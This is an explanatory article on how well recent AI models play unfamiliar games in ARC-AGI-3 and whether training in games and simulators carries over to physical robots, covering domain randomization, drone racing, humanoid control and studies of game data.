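ARC Prize's *Results* lists the scores up to late November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) adds two results from the standard harness. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes ARC Prize's figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives the figure for Claude Fable 5.2.

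| Release, 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The choice of harness changes which model is ahead. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra when both have to rely on notes, but narrowly loses when their best results are compared.

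Few other models come close. Inkling 2 Small, which the American company Thinking Machines released in November, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's earlier test, in which a model sees a few examples of a pattern and has to complete another. It scored 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, where a player has to explore the puzzles, so skill at static puzzles doesn't necessarily carry over.

### Fewer actions and a much larger bill

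With the adapter and the maximum reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It did this without being told that actions counted, because models aren't told how the test is scored. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game's mechanics, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected even successful models to need far more exploration than people do.

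Astra's notes partly show how it did this. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order. When ARC Prize let it run code in a separate test, it wrote small programs for individual games. For a maze with guards, it began with a pathfinding program, added combat rules, modelled how the guards patrolled and then checked its predictions against what happened.

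The efficiency applies only to actions, not to cost. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

Astra cost about 20 to 27 times as much as the human testers were paid. ARC Prize also makes a less informative comparison, between Astra's cost and the energy a human brain uses. A brain runs on about 20 watts, half of what Nvidia's robot computer draws at its lowest setting. In a 90-minute session it uses 0.03 kWh, which would cost 0.6 cents as electricity, or about 0.067 cents for each game attempted. By this measure Astra cost roughly half a million times as much as a person. But OpenAI's price has to cover chips, buildings and staff as well as electricity, while the figure for the brain leaves out even the rest of the body. A fair comparison would be between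 the brain's energy and the energy Astra used.

### Did developers train for the test?

Private games prevent a model from memorising solutions, but a developer could still train it on thousands of similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this might work: a model generates new puzzles in the same style, solves them, checks its answers and trains on the successful attempts. The foundation believes something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier tests. While solving a puzzle from one of those tests, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the test's number code for colours, which its instructions hadn't mentioned.

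Opus 5 raised the same suspicion, because Anthropic developed it after ARC-AGI-3 became public. Guanghan Ning tested the model on Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games he had made. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4, and that its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In one puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. It did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought these results were consistent with training on a particular type of puzzle.

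Greg Kamradt, the president of the ARC Prize Foundation, replied that neither game proves much. A puzzle with common mechanics may not test novelty, and the poor result on the unusual one could be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games, though it scored far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 did make broader gains on Witness, but they were smaller.

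Another detail supports Ning's suspicion. On Witness, Opus 5 statistically tied with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, but on ARC-AGI-2 it leads Kimi K3 by 90.4% to 60.4%. Either Witness measures something rather different, or Anthropic had prepared its model better for the foundation's tests, or both.

Results on other games suggest that the progress extends beyond one format. OpenAI points to GPT-5.6 Sol's win in a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training cutoff, though the training data could have included a great deal about the original game. Migdał and Grabowski, in *Kimi K3 is Open, Opus 5 is Good*, tested several July models on the puzzle game Baba Is You. The game is seven years old, but the models showed no sign of having memorised the solutions. *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* describes a ten-room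 dungeon that its author created in April as a private test. In August, Opus 5 became the first model to escape.

Testers can also keep a game's identity secret so that developers can't prepare for it. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* does this with 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game.

Developers probably did train their models on games of this kind, and this may account for part of the steep rise. The training can't have taught the models the rules of the private games, but it could teach habits that help in any unfamiliar game, such as trying each key once, changing one thing at a time and writing down what happened. Learning these habits does make a model more general. Under Chollet's definition, they would still count as priors, and the model would get less credit for using them.

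### Togelius and the top 100 games

In their 2026 paper, Togelius and colleagues argue that AI is still a long way from being able to play games in general. Togelius helped propose randomly drawn games as a test of intelligence in 2011. In NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, he said that the models he had tried on an updated benchmark "absolutely suck."

The paper finds a different weakness in each kind of system. Agents trained by reinforcement learning become experts at the exact game they practised. Programs that plan, such as those for chess and Go, are more flexible but need a fast and accurate simulation of the game, which most modern video games can't provide. Language models learned mostly from text rather than records of play, and they succeed at well-known games mainly when engineers build software to interpret the screen, manage memory and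 carry out actions.

Togelius and colleagues argue that the models program well because programming is a well-behaved game, with clear rules and immediate feedback, and developers have trained them on it extensively. On this account, the models are good at a game they have practised, and their skill won't necessarily carry over to games with vaguer goals.

They propose a much harder test. A system would have to play and win the top 100 games on Steam or the App Store without having trained on any of them, in about the playing time a person needs. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes them as saying that the field is "nowhere near solving" this and is "not even seriously attempting" it. According to the article, a curiosity-driven learner needed four million key presses, or about 37 hours, to finish a game, while people usually understand even new mechanics in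 under ten hours. Finishing a game is different from understanding its mechanics, so the gap may be smaller than these figures imply.

Part of the argument is now out of date. Togelius and colleagues wrote that when a language model is given a game it has not seen before, "the result is almost certain failure". That described the scores in March fairly, but by September GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of 55 private games. The model did not depend on software built for particular games. Even in the standard harness, it scored more than the 48% that OpenAI estimates for an average person on the easier public set.

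Their proposed test is still well beyond what ARC-AGI-3 measures, partly because of speed. In the experiment by Ying and colleagues, a model took 20 minutes to play two minutes of a game, or about ten seconds per decision. At that rate, a 20-hour game with one decision per second would take 200 hours, and someone would have to pause it 72,000 times. Newer models are faster, but a live opponent won't wait even ten seconds for each decision.

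Length also makes games harder. A person can finish most ARC-AGI-3 games in a few minutes, but a popular role-playing game may require the player to remember a character or a locked door from many hours earlier. Such games also often have no single goal. Popular Science gives the example of Red Dead Redemption, a western in which individual missions have clear endings but the point is largely to live as a troubled outlaw.

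The test would also be hard to run fairly. Players write guides to every popular game, so a language model has usually been trained on text about the top 100 even if it has never played them. Testers would need new releases or altered versions, such as those in AI GameStore.

### Unfamiliar three-dimensional worlds

In three-dimensional games, unlike games on a flat grid, the player sees only what is in front of the camera, has to judge distances and must keep acting while the scene changes. Two projects from 2025 tested agents in three-dimensional worlds they had not trained in.

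Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 combines an agent that follows instructions with the company's Gemini model. It sees the screen and acts through a keyboard and mouse. Google DeepMind reported that SIMA 2 completed more tasks than its predecessor in ASKA, a Viking survival game, and in a research version of Minecraft. The company said SIMA 2 still struggled with very long tasks and precise control. It could remember only a short stretch of play, because a longer memory would have made it too slow.

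Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Game-TARS*, went further in training on games. Their agent, from the Chinese company ByteDance, starts from a pretrained model and learns from more than 500 billion tokens (words, parts of words and their equivalents for images and actions), including recordings of play. It uses the same keyboard and mouse actions in every game. The researchers report that it played unfamiliar three-dimensional browser games almost as well as people playing them for the first time, and outperformed GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 at shooting games.

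These results are some of the best evidence that practice at many games can help with others. But commercial games share many conventions. The same four keys usually move the character, a bar usually shows its health, and doors usually open. An agent that has learned these conventions starts a new game with a large advantage, as an experienced human player does. ARC-AGI-3's designers deliberately removed such conventions. However, their games stand still between moves, while SIMA 2 had to act in real time. SIMA 2 also received its goals from a person, while an ARC-AGI-3 player has to work them out. Doing well at one test therefore doesn't imply doing well at the other.

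### What success at turn-based games shows

Chollet's objection to fixed games does not apply to the results on private ARC-AGI-3 games. No developer could have practised those games, and a model scores higher if it learns from very few actions. The leading models can explore an unfamiliar system, infer its rules and goal, and make a plan that works. That is a much more general ability than any one copy of AlphaZero had.

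This progress only partly supports the games view. The systems that handle unfamiliar games best began as language models, which their developers then trained further by reinforcement learning. A system much closer to DQN won a preview competition for ARC-AGI-3 in 2025. It used a small image network that learned which actions were likely to change the picture, and it scored 12.58% on three hidden games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the system's method as a guided search that relied on finding a winning combination by chance. Reinforcement learning was useful in both cases, but the large gains were in models that already had broad knowledge from text.

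Counting actions also understates the resources the new skill requires. The designers treat the number of actions as a stand-in for data, time, computing and risk. That works for people, because the clock would run out if they thought for an hour between moves, but a model can do a great deal of computing before each move with no penalty in the game or the score.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached general intelligence. It notes that its games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and that each has a fixed goal. A player can therefore learn a rule from one clear observation and rely on it. In a world with chance, hidden changes or other players, a player might have to repeat the observation many times, and the situation could change before the model finished thinking.

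## Does learning in games and simulators carry over to physical robots?

A physical robot has to cope with the randomness and time pressure that ARC-AGI-3 leaves out. Even so, engineers train many robots in simulators and then run the policy on the real machine, a method called sim-to-real transfer. This works very well for walking and flying, but less well for using hands. Training on recordings of people playing video games also seems to help robots a little, though researchers have measured most of that benefit in simulators.

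### Training over many versions of the physics

No simulator matches a real robot exactly, and a policy trained in only one version of the physics may depend on that version's errors. Programmers usually address this with domain randomization, varying the simulator's physics and appearance during training in the hope that the real world will fall within the range covered. Josh Tobin and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, named the method in 2017. They trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images with random colours, lighting and camera positions, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 cm.

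Formally, training looks for the policy π that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\left[\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\,\xi}\left[\sum_t r_t\right]\right]$$

Here ξ is one set of simulator settings, such as a particular friction and motor delay, $p$ is the distribution from which the program draws a new set for each attempt, and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The inner average is the policy's expected total reward under one set of settings, which the outer average then averages over all the sets.

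Suppose a robot has to lift a plastic cup that weighs 3 N (about 300 g). Two fingers press on it from opposite sides, each with force $F$, and friction can support a weight of $2\mu F$, where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction. The cup collapses if $F$ exceeds 9 N. As the hand closes, $F$ rises by 20 N per second. The policy sets the value of $F$ at which it signals the motor to stop, but if the motor responds a tenth of a second late, $F$ rises by another 2 N.

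The program picks one of two friction values and one of two delay values, each with equal probability. The reward is 1 if the robot lifts the cup intact and 0 otherwise.

| Friction | Delay | Choices that work | Stop at 3 N | Stop at 6.5 N | Stop at 8 N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 3 to 9 N | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| 0.5 | 0.1 s | 1 to 7 N | Holds | Holds | Crushes |
| 0.25 | None | 6 to 9 N | Drops | Holds | Holds |
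| 0.25 | 0.1 s | 4 to 7 N | Drops | Holds | Crushes |
| **Average reward** | | | **0.5** | **1** | **0.5** |

If the programmer trained the policy only with high friction and no delay, and gave it a small bonus for a light grip, it would learn to stop at 3 N. That force works in the simulator, but a real cup with half the friction would slip out of the robot's hand. If the policy trained on all four combinations, it would learn to use between 6 and 7 N, which works in every case.

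The programmer still has to choose the ranges. A wet cup with a friction of 0.2 needs 7.5 N, so a policy that stops at 6.5 N would drop it if the motor had no delay. Ranges can also be too wide. If the delay could be as long as 0.2 seconds, no single choice would work in all four cases, and the best one would fail a quarter of the time.

A policy with memory can avoid that compromise. It could stop soon after touching the cup, work out the delay from how far the force overshoots, and then aim for a final force of 7 N, which holds the cup at either friction. Randomization can therefore teach a policy to measure properties of the machine it is running on, as well as to be cautious.

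### A robot hand and a Rubik's Cube

OpenAI's Rubik's Cube hand relied on this kind of adaptation. Ilge Akkaya, Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues described it in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). An ordinary program worked out which faces to turn. The neural network had to turn them with five fingers and reposition the cube between turns without dropping it.

The network trained entirely in simulation. It started with one version of the physics, and the software widened the range of each setting, such as the cube's size or the friction of the fingers, whenever the network performed well at the current limit. Training took the equivalent of about 13,000 years, more than a quarter of what OpenAI Five needed for Dota. When the researchers erased the trained network's memory mid-attempt, the hand slowed down, then recovered as the network adapted to the physics again.

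The real hand solved the hardest scrambles in two of ten attempts. In six, it reached the halfway point, which is equivalent to solving an easier scramble. A full solution took 43 operations (26 turns and 17 changes of position), so if all were equally risky, the hand must have got each one right about 96% of the time to succeed in 20% of attempts. A policy trained with ranges chosen by people completed only about two operations before failing, compared with 27 for the best policy.

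The hand also kept working when the researchers put a rubber glove on it or tied two of its fingers together, although its training had included neither condition. The best results depended on a cube with internal sensors that measured how far each face had turned. The project showed that a difficult hand skill can transfer from a simulator, but learning to handle one object took thousands of simulated years, and the hand still failed at the hardest scrambles eight times out of ten.

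### A racing drone that corrected its simulator

Engineers can also use a small amount of real data to reduce a simulator's errors. Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich did this with Swift, an autonomous racing drone they presented in *Nature* in 2023. They first trained its policy for 100 million steps in simulation, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. They then flew the real drone for about 50 seconds and compared its flight with the simulator's predictions.

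The comparison showed two kinds of error. The simulator calculated some of the forces on the drone incorrectly, and the drone's estimate of its own position was inaccurate when its camera image blurred. Kaufmann and colleagues fitted a model to each kind of error, added both models to the simulator and trained the policy a little longer.

Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, and its fastest race was half a second quicker than the best human time. Four of its ten losses followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and in the other two it was slower. Swift reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for expert pilots, so its success came partly from faster reactions and not only from better decisions. It was also given the positions of the gates in advance, but it couldn't continue after a crash, whereas the human pilots sometimes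 could.

A drone in an empty hall is unusually easy to simulate because it touches nothing in normal flight. Swift's result is strong evidence for sim-to-real transfer under those conditions, but weaker evidence for a kitchen robot, which has to touch things constantly.

### Why walking transfers better than handling objects

Simulator training has become a standard way to teach legged robots to walk, even though every step involves contact with the ground, which is hard to simulate accurately. In 2020 Joonho Lee and colleagues at the Swiss university ETH Zurich trained a controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in a simulator that had only rigid ground. The real robot then walked through mud, snow, loose rubble and running water.

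Companies now do this on a very large scale. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid control system with three layers. The slowest interprets the scene and the instruction. The middle layer uses cameras, touch sensors and joint positions to set targets for every joint 200 times a second. The fastest, called System 0, keeps the robot balanced and sends commands to the motors a thousand times a second.

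System 0, a small network with 10 million parameters, learned to imitate over 1,000 hours of human movement. It trained entirely in simulation, using domain randomization across more than 200,000 copies of the environment. Even at real-time speed, these would produce about 550 years of experience a day. The network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code and ran on the physical robots without further training.

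In Figure's demonstration, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, performing 61 actions in a row. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that Figure didn't publish error rates or say how many attempts the video took. The demonstration shows that the robot can keep its balance while working, but not how often it finishes the job.

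Walking is easier to transfer than handling objects, mainly because it depends on a body that engineers designed. They can weigh each leg, measure each motor and put the results into the simulator. Handling also depends on the object, and a home contains thousands of objects whose weight and slipperiness nobody has measured. Soft objects such as towels and duvets are harder still because simulators need a lot of computation to predict how they bend.

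Many walking controllers don't use cameras, so visual differences between simulation and reality don't affect them. System 0, for example, receives only the positions of the joints and the motion of the body. A policy that picks up cups has to find them in an image, so it can fail if a real kitchen looks different from the simulated ones it trained on.

Walking also tolerates small errors better than grasping does. If a foot lands a centimetre from its target, the robot has still taken a step and can correct its balance with the next one. But a fingertip that is a centimetre off may miss a cup's handle or knock the cup over, which makes the next attempt harder.

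### Do ordinary video games help robots?

The simulators described so far were built to imitate the robot that would use the policy. Commercial games were not, and pressing a key to walk forward teaches a player nothing about balance. But a player does have to notice what is on the screen, decide what to do and respond to the result. A network that learns to do this from recordings of play may need less practice when it later learns to control a robot.

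Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *D2E*. Fourteen people recorded 335 hours of play in 31 games, including Minecraft, Grand Theft Auto V and Stardew Valley. Software saved the screen together with every key press and mouse movement. The researchers then trained a model to infer from video alone which keys a player had pressed, and used it to label 1,055 hours of play from YouTube.

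The labelling model works mainly because it can look a tenth of a second ahead in the footage, since a key press only becomes visible once the character has responded to it. In familiar games, the model identified 73% of key presses when it could look ahead and 39% when it couldn't. On Battlefield 6, which was not in its training data, it identified 48% without any examples from that game, so the labels on unfamiliar games contain many mistakes.

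Choi and colleagues started with InternVL3-1B, a small network already trained on images and text. They trained it to predict players' actions in games, then fine-tuned it on demonstrations of robot tasks to produce a vision-language-action model that could control a robot. They did not train the baseline model on the games.

| Training before the robot demonstrations | LIBERO | Meta-World | CANVAS | Real arm |
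|---|---|---|---|---|
| No games | 84.8% | 19.9% | 75.3% | 70% |
| 259 hours recorded by people | 96.6% | 25.0% | 75.3% | 80% |
| The same, plus labelled YouTube video | 92.2% | 24.8% | 83.3% | 80% |

LIBERO and Meta-World are simulators that test how well robot arms move objects. CANVAS, also a simulator, tests navigation, sometimes with misleading instructions. According to the paper's summary, a single model scored 96.6% on LIBERO and 83.3% on CANVAS, but those scores come from different versions of the model. YouTube video improved the navigation results but worsened those on LIBERO. Choi and colleagues think this is because handling objects requires more precise examples, which is consistent with the errors in the labels.

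More than four-fifths of the improvement on LIBERO came from its ten longest tasks, where success rose from 54.2% to 93.6%. On the other thirty tasks, the baseline already averaged 95%. Games may therefore have helped the model more with keeping track of a sequence of actions than with grasping things.

The only test on a physical robot was much smaller. A low-cost SO101 arm had to pick up a blue cube and put it in a white box after training on 208 demonstrations. The two versions trained on games each succeeded in 24 of 30 trials, compared with 21 for the baseline. Two equally good policies would differ by at least three successes almost half the time by chance, so this result is weak evidence that game data helps a real arm.

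*Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining* (Zhou, Shan and colleagues, 2026) used some of the same recordings with a stronger starting model that could already control robots. The model was trained on 223 hours of play from 20 games, learning to predict the player's actions over the next second and what the screen would show. After fine-tuning on robot demonstrations, it succeeded in 1,811 of 2,000 LIBERO trials (90.55%), compared with 1,718 (85.90%) without the game training.

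Results on individual tasks differed widely from that average. The model improved on 24 of the 40 tasks, got worse on ten and stayed the same on six. Its successes at putting two mugs on their plates rose from 14 to 30 out of 50, while its successes at putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket fell from 42 to 24. On the long tasks, where Choi and colleagues found their biggest gain, it improved by only 2.4 percentage points. Its largest gains were on tasks that vary the objects or their arrangement. If games taught one skill that robots generally lack, the two studies would probably have found gains on more similar tasks.

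Zhou and colleagues also point out that the game-trained model had more training. It processed about 1.6 million game samples before the robot stage, which used 640,000 samples for each of the four groups of tasks. They didn't train another copy for equally long on something else, such as ordinary video, and they made only one training run of each kind. Choi and colleagues' baseline has the same weakness, since it also skipped a stage of training. Both studies show that adding a stage of game training can raise scores in a simulator, but not that the games themselves were responsible.

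Investors are betting that much more game data will produce clearer results. General Intuition, which also helped build the MIRA world model, has access to billions of clips from Medal, a site where players share moments from their games, according to The Robot Report's *General Intuition raises $320M to use video game data to train robots* (2026). Each clip comes with a record of which buttons the player pressed and when, so the company doesn't need a model to infer them, as *D2E* did. General Intuition argues that such clips show how people perceive a scene and act in it, which text can only describe.

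The report values the company at $2.3 billion but gives no results from a robot, and MIRA only imitates a game. To show that the clips are useful for robots, a company would have to train two copies of the same model, one with the clips and one with an equal amount of other video, and test both on the same robot.

### A cooking game made for training robots

Games can resemble robot tasks more closely when players use their hands. Li, Zhu and colleagues built a virtual-reality cooking game called Project Kitchen (*From Gameplay to Policy*, 2026). Players wear a headset and follow recipes by grasping, pouring and using tools with their bare hands, while the software tracks 26 joints in each hand. The game already has to check whether a player has completed each step, so it can label the recordings automatically.

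The researchers trained a network on ten hours of play to predict from an image where a hand would touch an object and where the hand would then go. The robot's policy received these predictions as extra input. The researchers didn't try to make the robot, a Unitree G1, copy the players' finger movements, because it had a simple gripper. The policy also learned from ten demonstrations of each of three tasks, in which a person controlled the robot.

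| Training | Pick and place | Pour | Use a tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot demonstrations only | 10/20 | 8/20 | 12/20 | 30/60 |
| Same network with hints, but no game data | 11/20 | 8/20 | 9/20 | 28/60 |
| With game data | 14/20 | 12/20 | 15/20 | 41/60 |

The middle row is a control, and it shows that the larger network did not help by itself. The improvement from 28 to 41 successes is unlikely to be luck, although 60 trials is a small number. This result is better evidence that play can help a physical robot than the SO101 experiment was.

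But Project Kitchen's designers, unlike those of Minecraft or Rocket League, chose the movements they wanted robots to learn and built a game around them. The result supports using games to collect demonstrations cheaply, but it provides little evidence about whether skill at existing games transfers to robots.

The benefit also shrank when the robot had more demonstrations of its own. In simulation, game data raised the average success rate by 10.0 percentage points when the policy had five demonstrations per task, but by 4.3 points when it had 50. With game data and five demonstrations per task, the policy succeeded 74.7% of the time, close to the 76.5% it reached with 50 demonstrations and no game data.

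### Learning from robots and from people

Recordings of robots and of people doing household tasks are an alternative to game data for training robots. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) presents a vision-language-action model that cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes where it had not trained. To clean a bedroom, the model first writes itself a short instruction, such as "pick up the pillow". It then produces 50 sets of joint movements for the next second, and repeats the process.

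π0.5 learned from about 400 hours of data from mobile robots like the ones in the tests, together with data from other robots, web images and text, and spoken instructions from people who coached a robot through a task. The company then left out one source at a time to see which ones mattered. The percentages below are averages over parts of a task, such as how many of the objects the robot put away.

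| Training data | Cleaning tasks | Moving unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| Without web data | 82% | 74% |
| Without earlier data from various other robots | 67% | 49% |
| Without stationary robots in many homes | 57% | 31% |

Web data helped the robot recognise objects it had not handled before, but made almost no difference to how well it cleaned. Data from other robots helped more in both tests, even when those robots had a different shape or couldn't move around. Training in a variety of environments also helped. After training in about 100 of them, the model did nearly as well in a new home as a version that had trained in that home.

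Figure has put more emphasis on recordings of people, which it collects through a phone app. *Introducing Index* says the company built the system because data from outside suppliers wasn't varied or good enough. Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, reports that more than 90,000 people contribute each week and together add 35 minutes of recordings every second. At that rate, Figure collects about 50,000 hours a day, and every ten minutes it collects as much as all the play recorded for *D2E*.

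In September 2026 Figure tested Helix 2.5, a model trained on this data, in 30 homes it had rented around San Francisco. The robots had to tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels, and they completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). A model trained without the recordings of people completed 9%, according to Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026), or 8%, according to Fox.

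According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying test, and a trial failed if a person stepped in for safety. The homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to the robots, but Figure had already trained the model on all three chores elsewhere. If each chore had a 56% chance of success, a robot would finish all three in one home about 18% of the time.

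Both models started with random weights, and the 9% model learned only from the examples of the three chores. The experiment therefore shows that pretraining on recordings of people is much better than no pretraining, but not that it is better than pretraining on web images and text, which Figure used as the starting point for Helix 02.

Robot builders usually start from a model trained on text, but Helix 2.5 learned to do household chores without starting from one. This counts in favour of the view that physical experience can be a foundation in its own right, although the experience came from human bodies rather than the robot's.

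Some of Figure's competitors think its model can't generalise at all, according to the headline of 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with a 56% success rate in 30 unfamiliar homes, unless the homes were much more alike than Figure suggests. According to Salvador, Figure itself says that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

The results also bear on Brooks's doubts about learning dexterity from video. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that a robot learned to navigate cluttered rooms solely from video of people, but navigation doesn't require dexterity. Helix 2.5 still needed training specifically on folding towels, which does.

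### Can cheap data replace robot data?

Sergey Levine, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, thinks learning in games and simulators can't carry over to physical robots. His 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI* discusses three substitutes for robot data: simulation, video of people, and hand-held grippers that people use to record movements. He compares these substitutes to a spork, which isn't very good as either a spoon or a fork.

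He starts from the fact that a person has to decide how the substitute corresponds to the robot, for example which simulator settings to randomise or how a five-fingered hand in a video maps onto a gripper. The robot can then learn only behaviour that works under that mapping, so it misses anything it could do that the substitute can't show.

Levine adds that more capable models make this worse, because they are better at telling a simulated kitchen from a real one, or a human hand from a robot's, and may then learn separate behaviour for each. Researchers can hide the differences, for example by blurring the images, but this also hides information the robot could use. He concludes that models should learn how to act mainly from real robots, with other data as a supplement for learning about the world and what people do in it.

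Several of the results fit his view. The benefit of Project Kitchen fell by more than half as robot demonstrations increased, as one would expect from a supplement. Even Swift, which learned almost everything in simulation, improved after 50 seconds of real flight. In the tests of π0.5, removing data from other robots hurt performance more than removing web data.

Walking is a clear exception. System 0 learned to balance a humanoid using simulation and recordings of people, with no practice on a physical robot. Levine's worry about mapping applies less here because the simulator models the same robot, so the main remaining problem is to get the physics roughly right. His argument is much stronger for handling unfamiliar objects than for robots in general.

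The main reply to Levine is that robot data is too expensive to collect on the scale that made language models successful. Choi and colleagues compare their game recordings with DROID, a collection of robot demonstrations of about the same length. Collecting DROID took 50 people at 13 institutions 12 months, while the game recordings took 14 people one month. If everyone worked throughout, DROID took about 43 times as much labour. At that ratio, game data could be worth collecting even if an hour of it taught a robot only a twentieth as much as an hour of robot data.

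Whether play teaches that much is uncertain. In the simulated version of the cooking experiment, ten hours of play replaced nearly 45 demonstrations for each of three tasks. If a demonstration takes two minutes, including putting the objects back, recording that many more would have taken about four and a half hours, less than half the time spent playing. Play would be the better choice if the same ten hours helped with dozens of tasks, or if thousands of people played at home without needing a robot.

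Levine, General Intuition and Figure all have a commercial interest in this question. Levine's company, Physical Intelligence, collects robot data, while the other two have invested in the alternatives. Their approaches partly overlap, since Physical Intelligence also uses web data and Figure still trains its robots on each chore. They disagree about how much robot data a general-purpose machine will need once it has learned everything it can from other sources.

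### What training can't change

More training in simulation can improve a robot's policy and bring it closer to the limits of its hardware, but it can't change those limits. Swift's drone weighed 870 g, and its propellers could produce about 4.1 times its weight in thrust. Some of that thrust had to hold the drone up, which left at most four times its weight to push it sideways. Its tightest possible level turn at 20 metres per second therefore had a radius of about 10 metres.

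Practice also cannot add energy to a humanoid's battery or help its motors shed heat. Parts wear out after training ends. Domain randomization can prepare a policy for slightly loose gears, but someone still has to repair a broken one.

A policy also can't use information that the robot's sensors don't collect. Figure added palm cameras, and fingertip sensors that can detect a force equal to the weight of three grams, so that its robots could pick a single pill out of a box. The company says the robots couldn't do this or several other tasks without the added cameras and sensors.

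Training in a simulator also doesn't remove the need to test in the real world, where trials can't be sped up. To be about 95% confident that a robot fails less than 1% of the time, its makers need roughly 300 successes in a row. For the four-minute dishwasher task, that takes 20 hours of continuous work, or four full charges of a five-hour battery. A simulator could run the same 300 trials in minutes, but the result would be only as reliable as the simulator.
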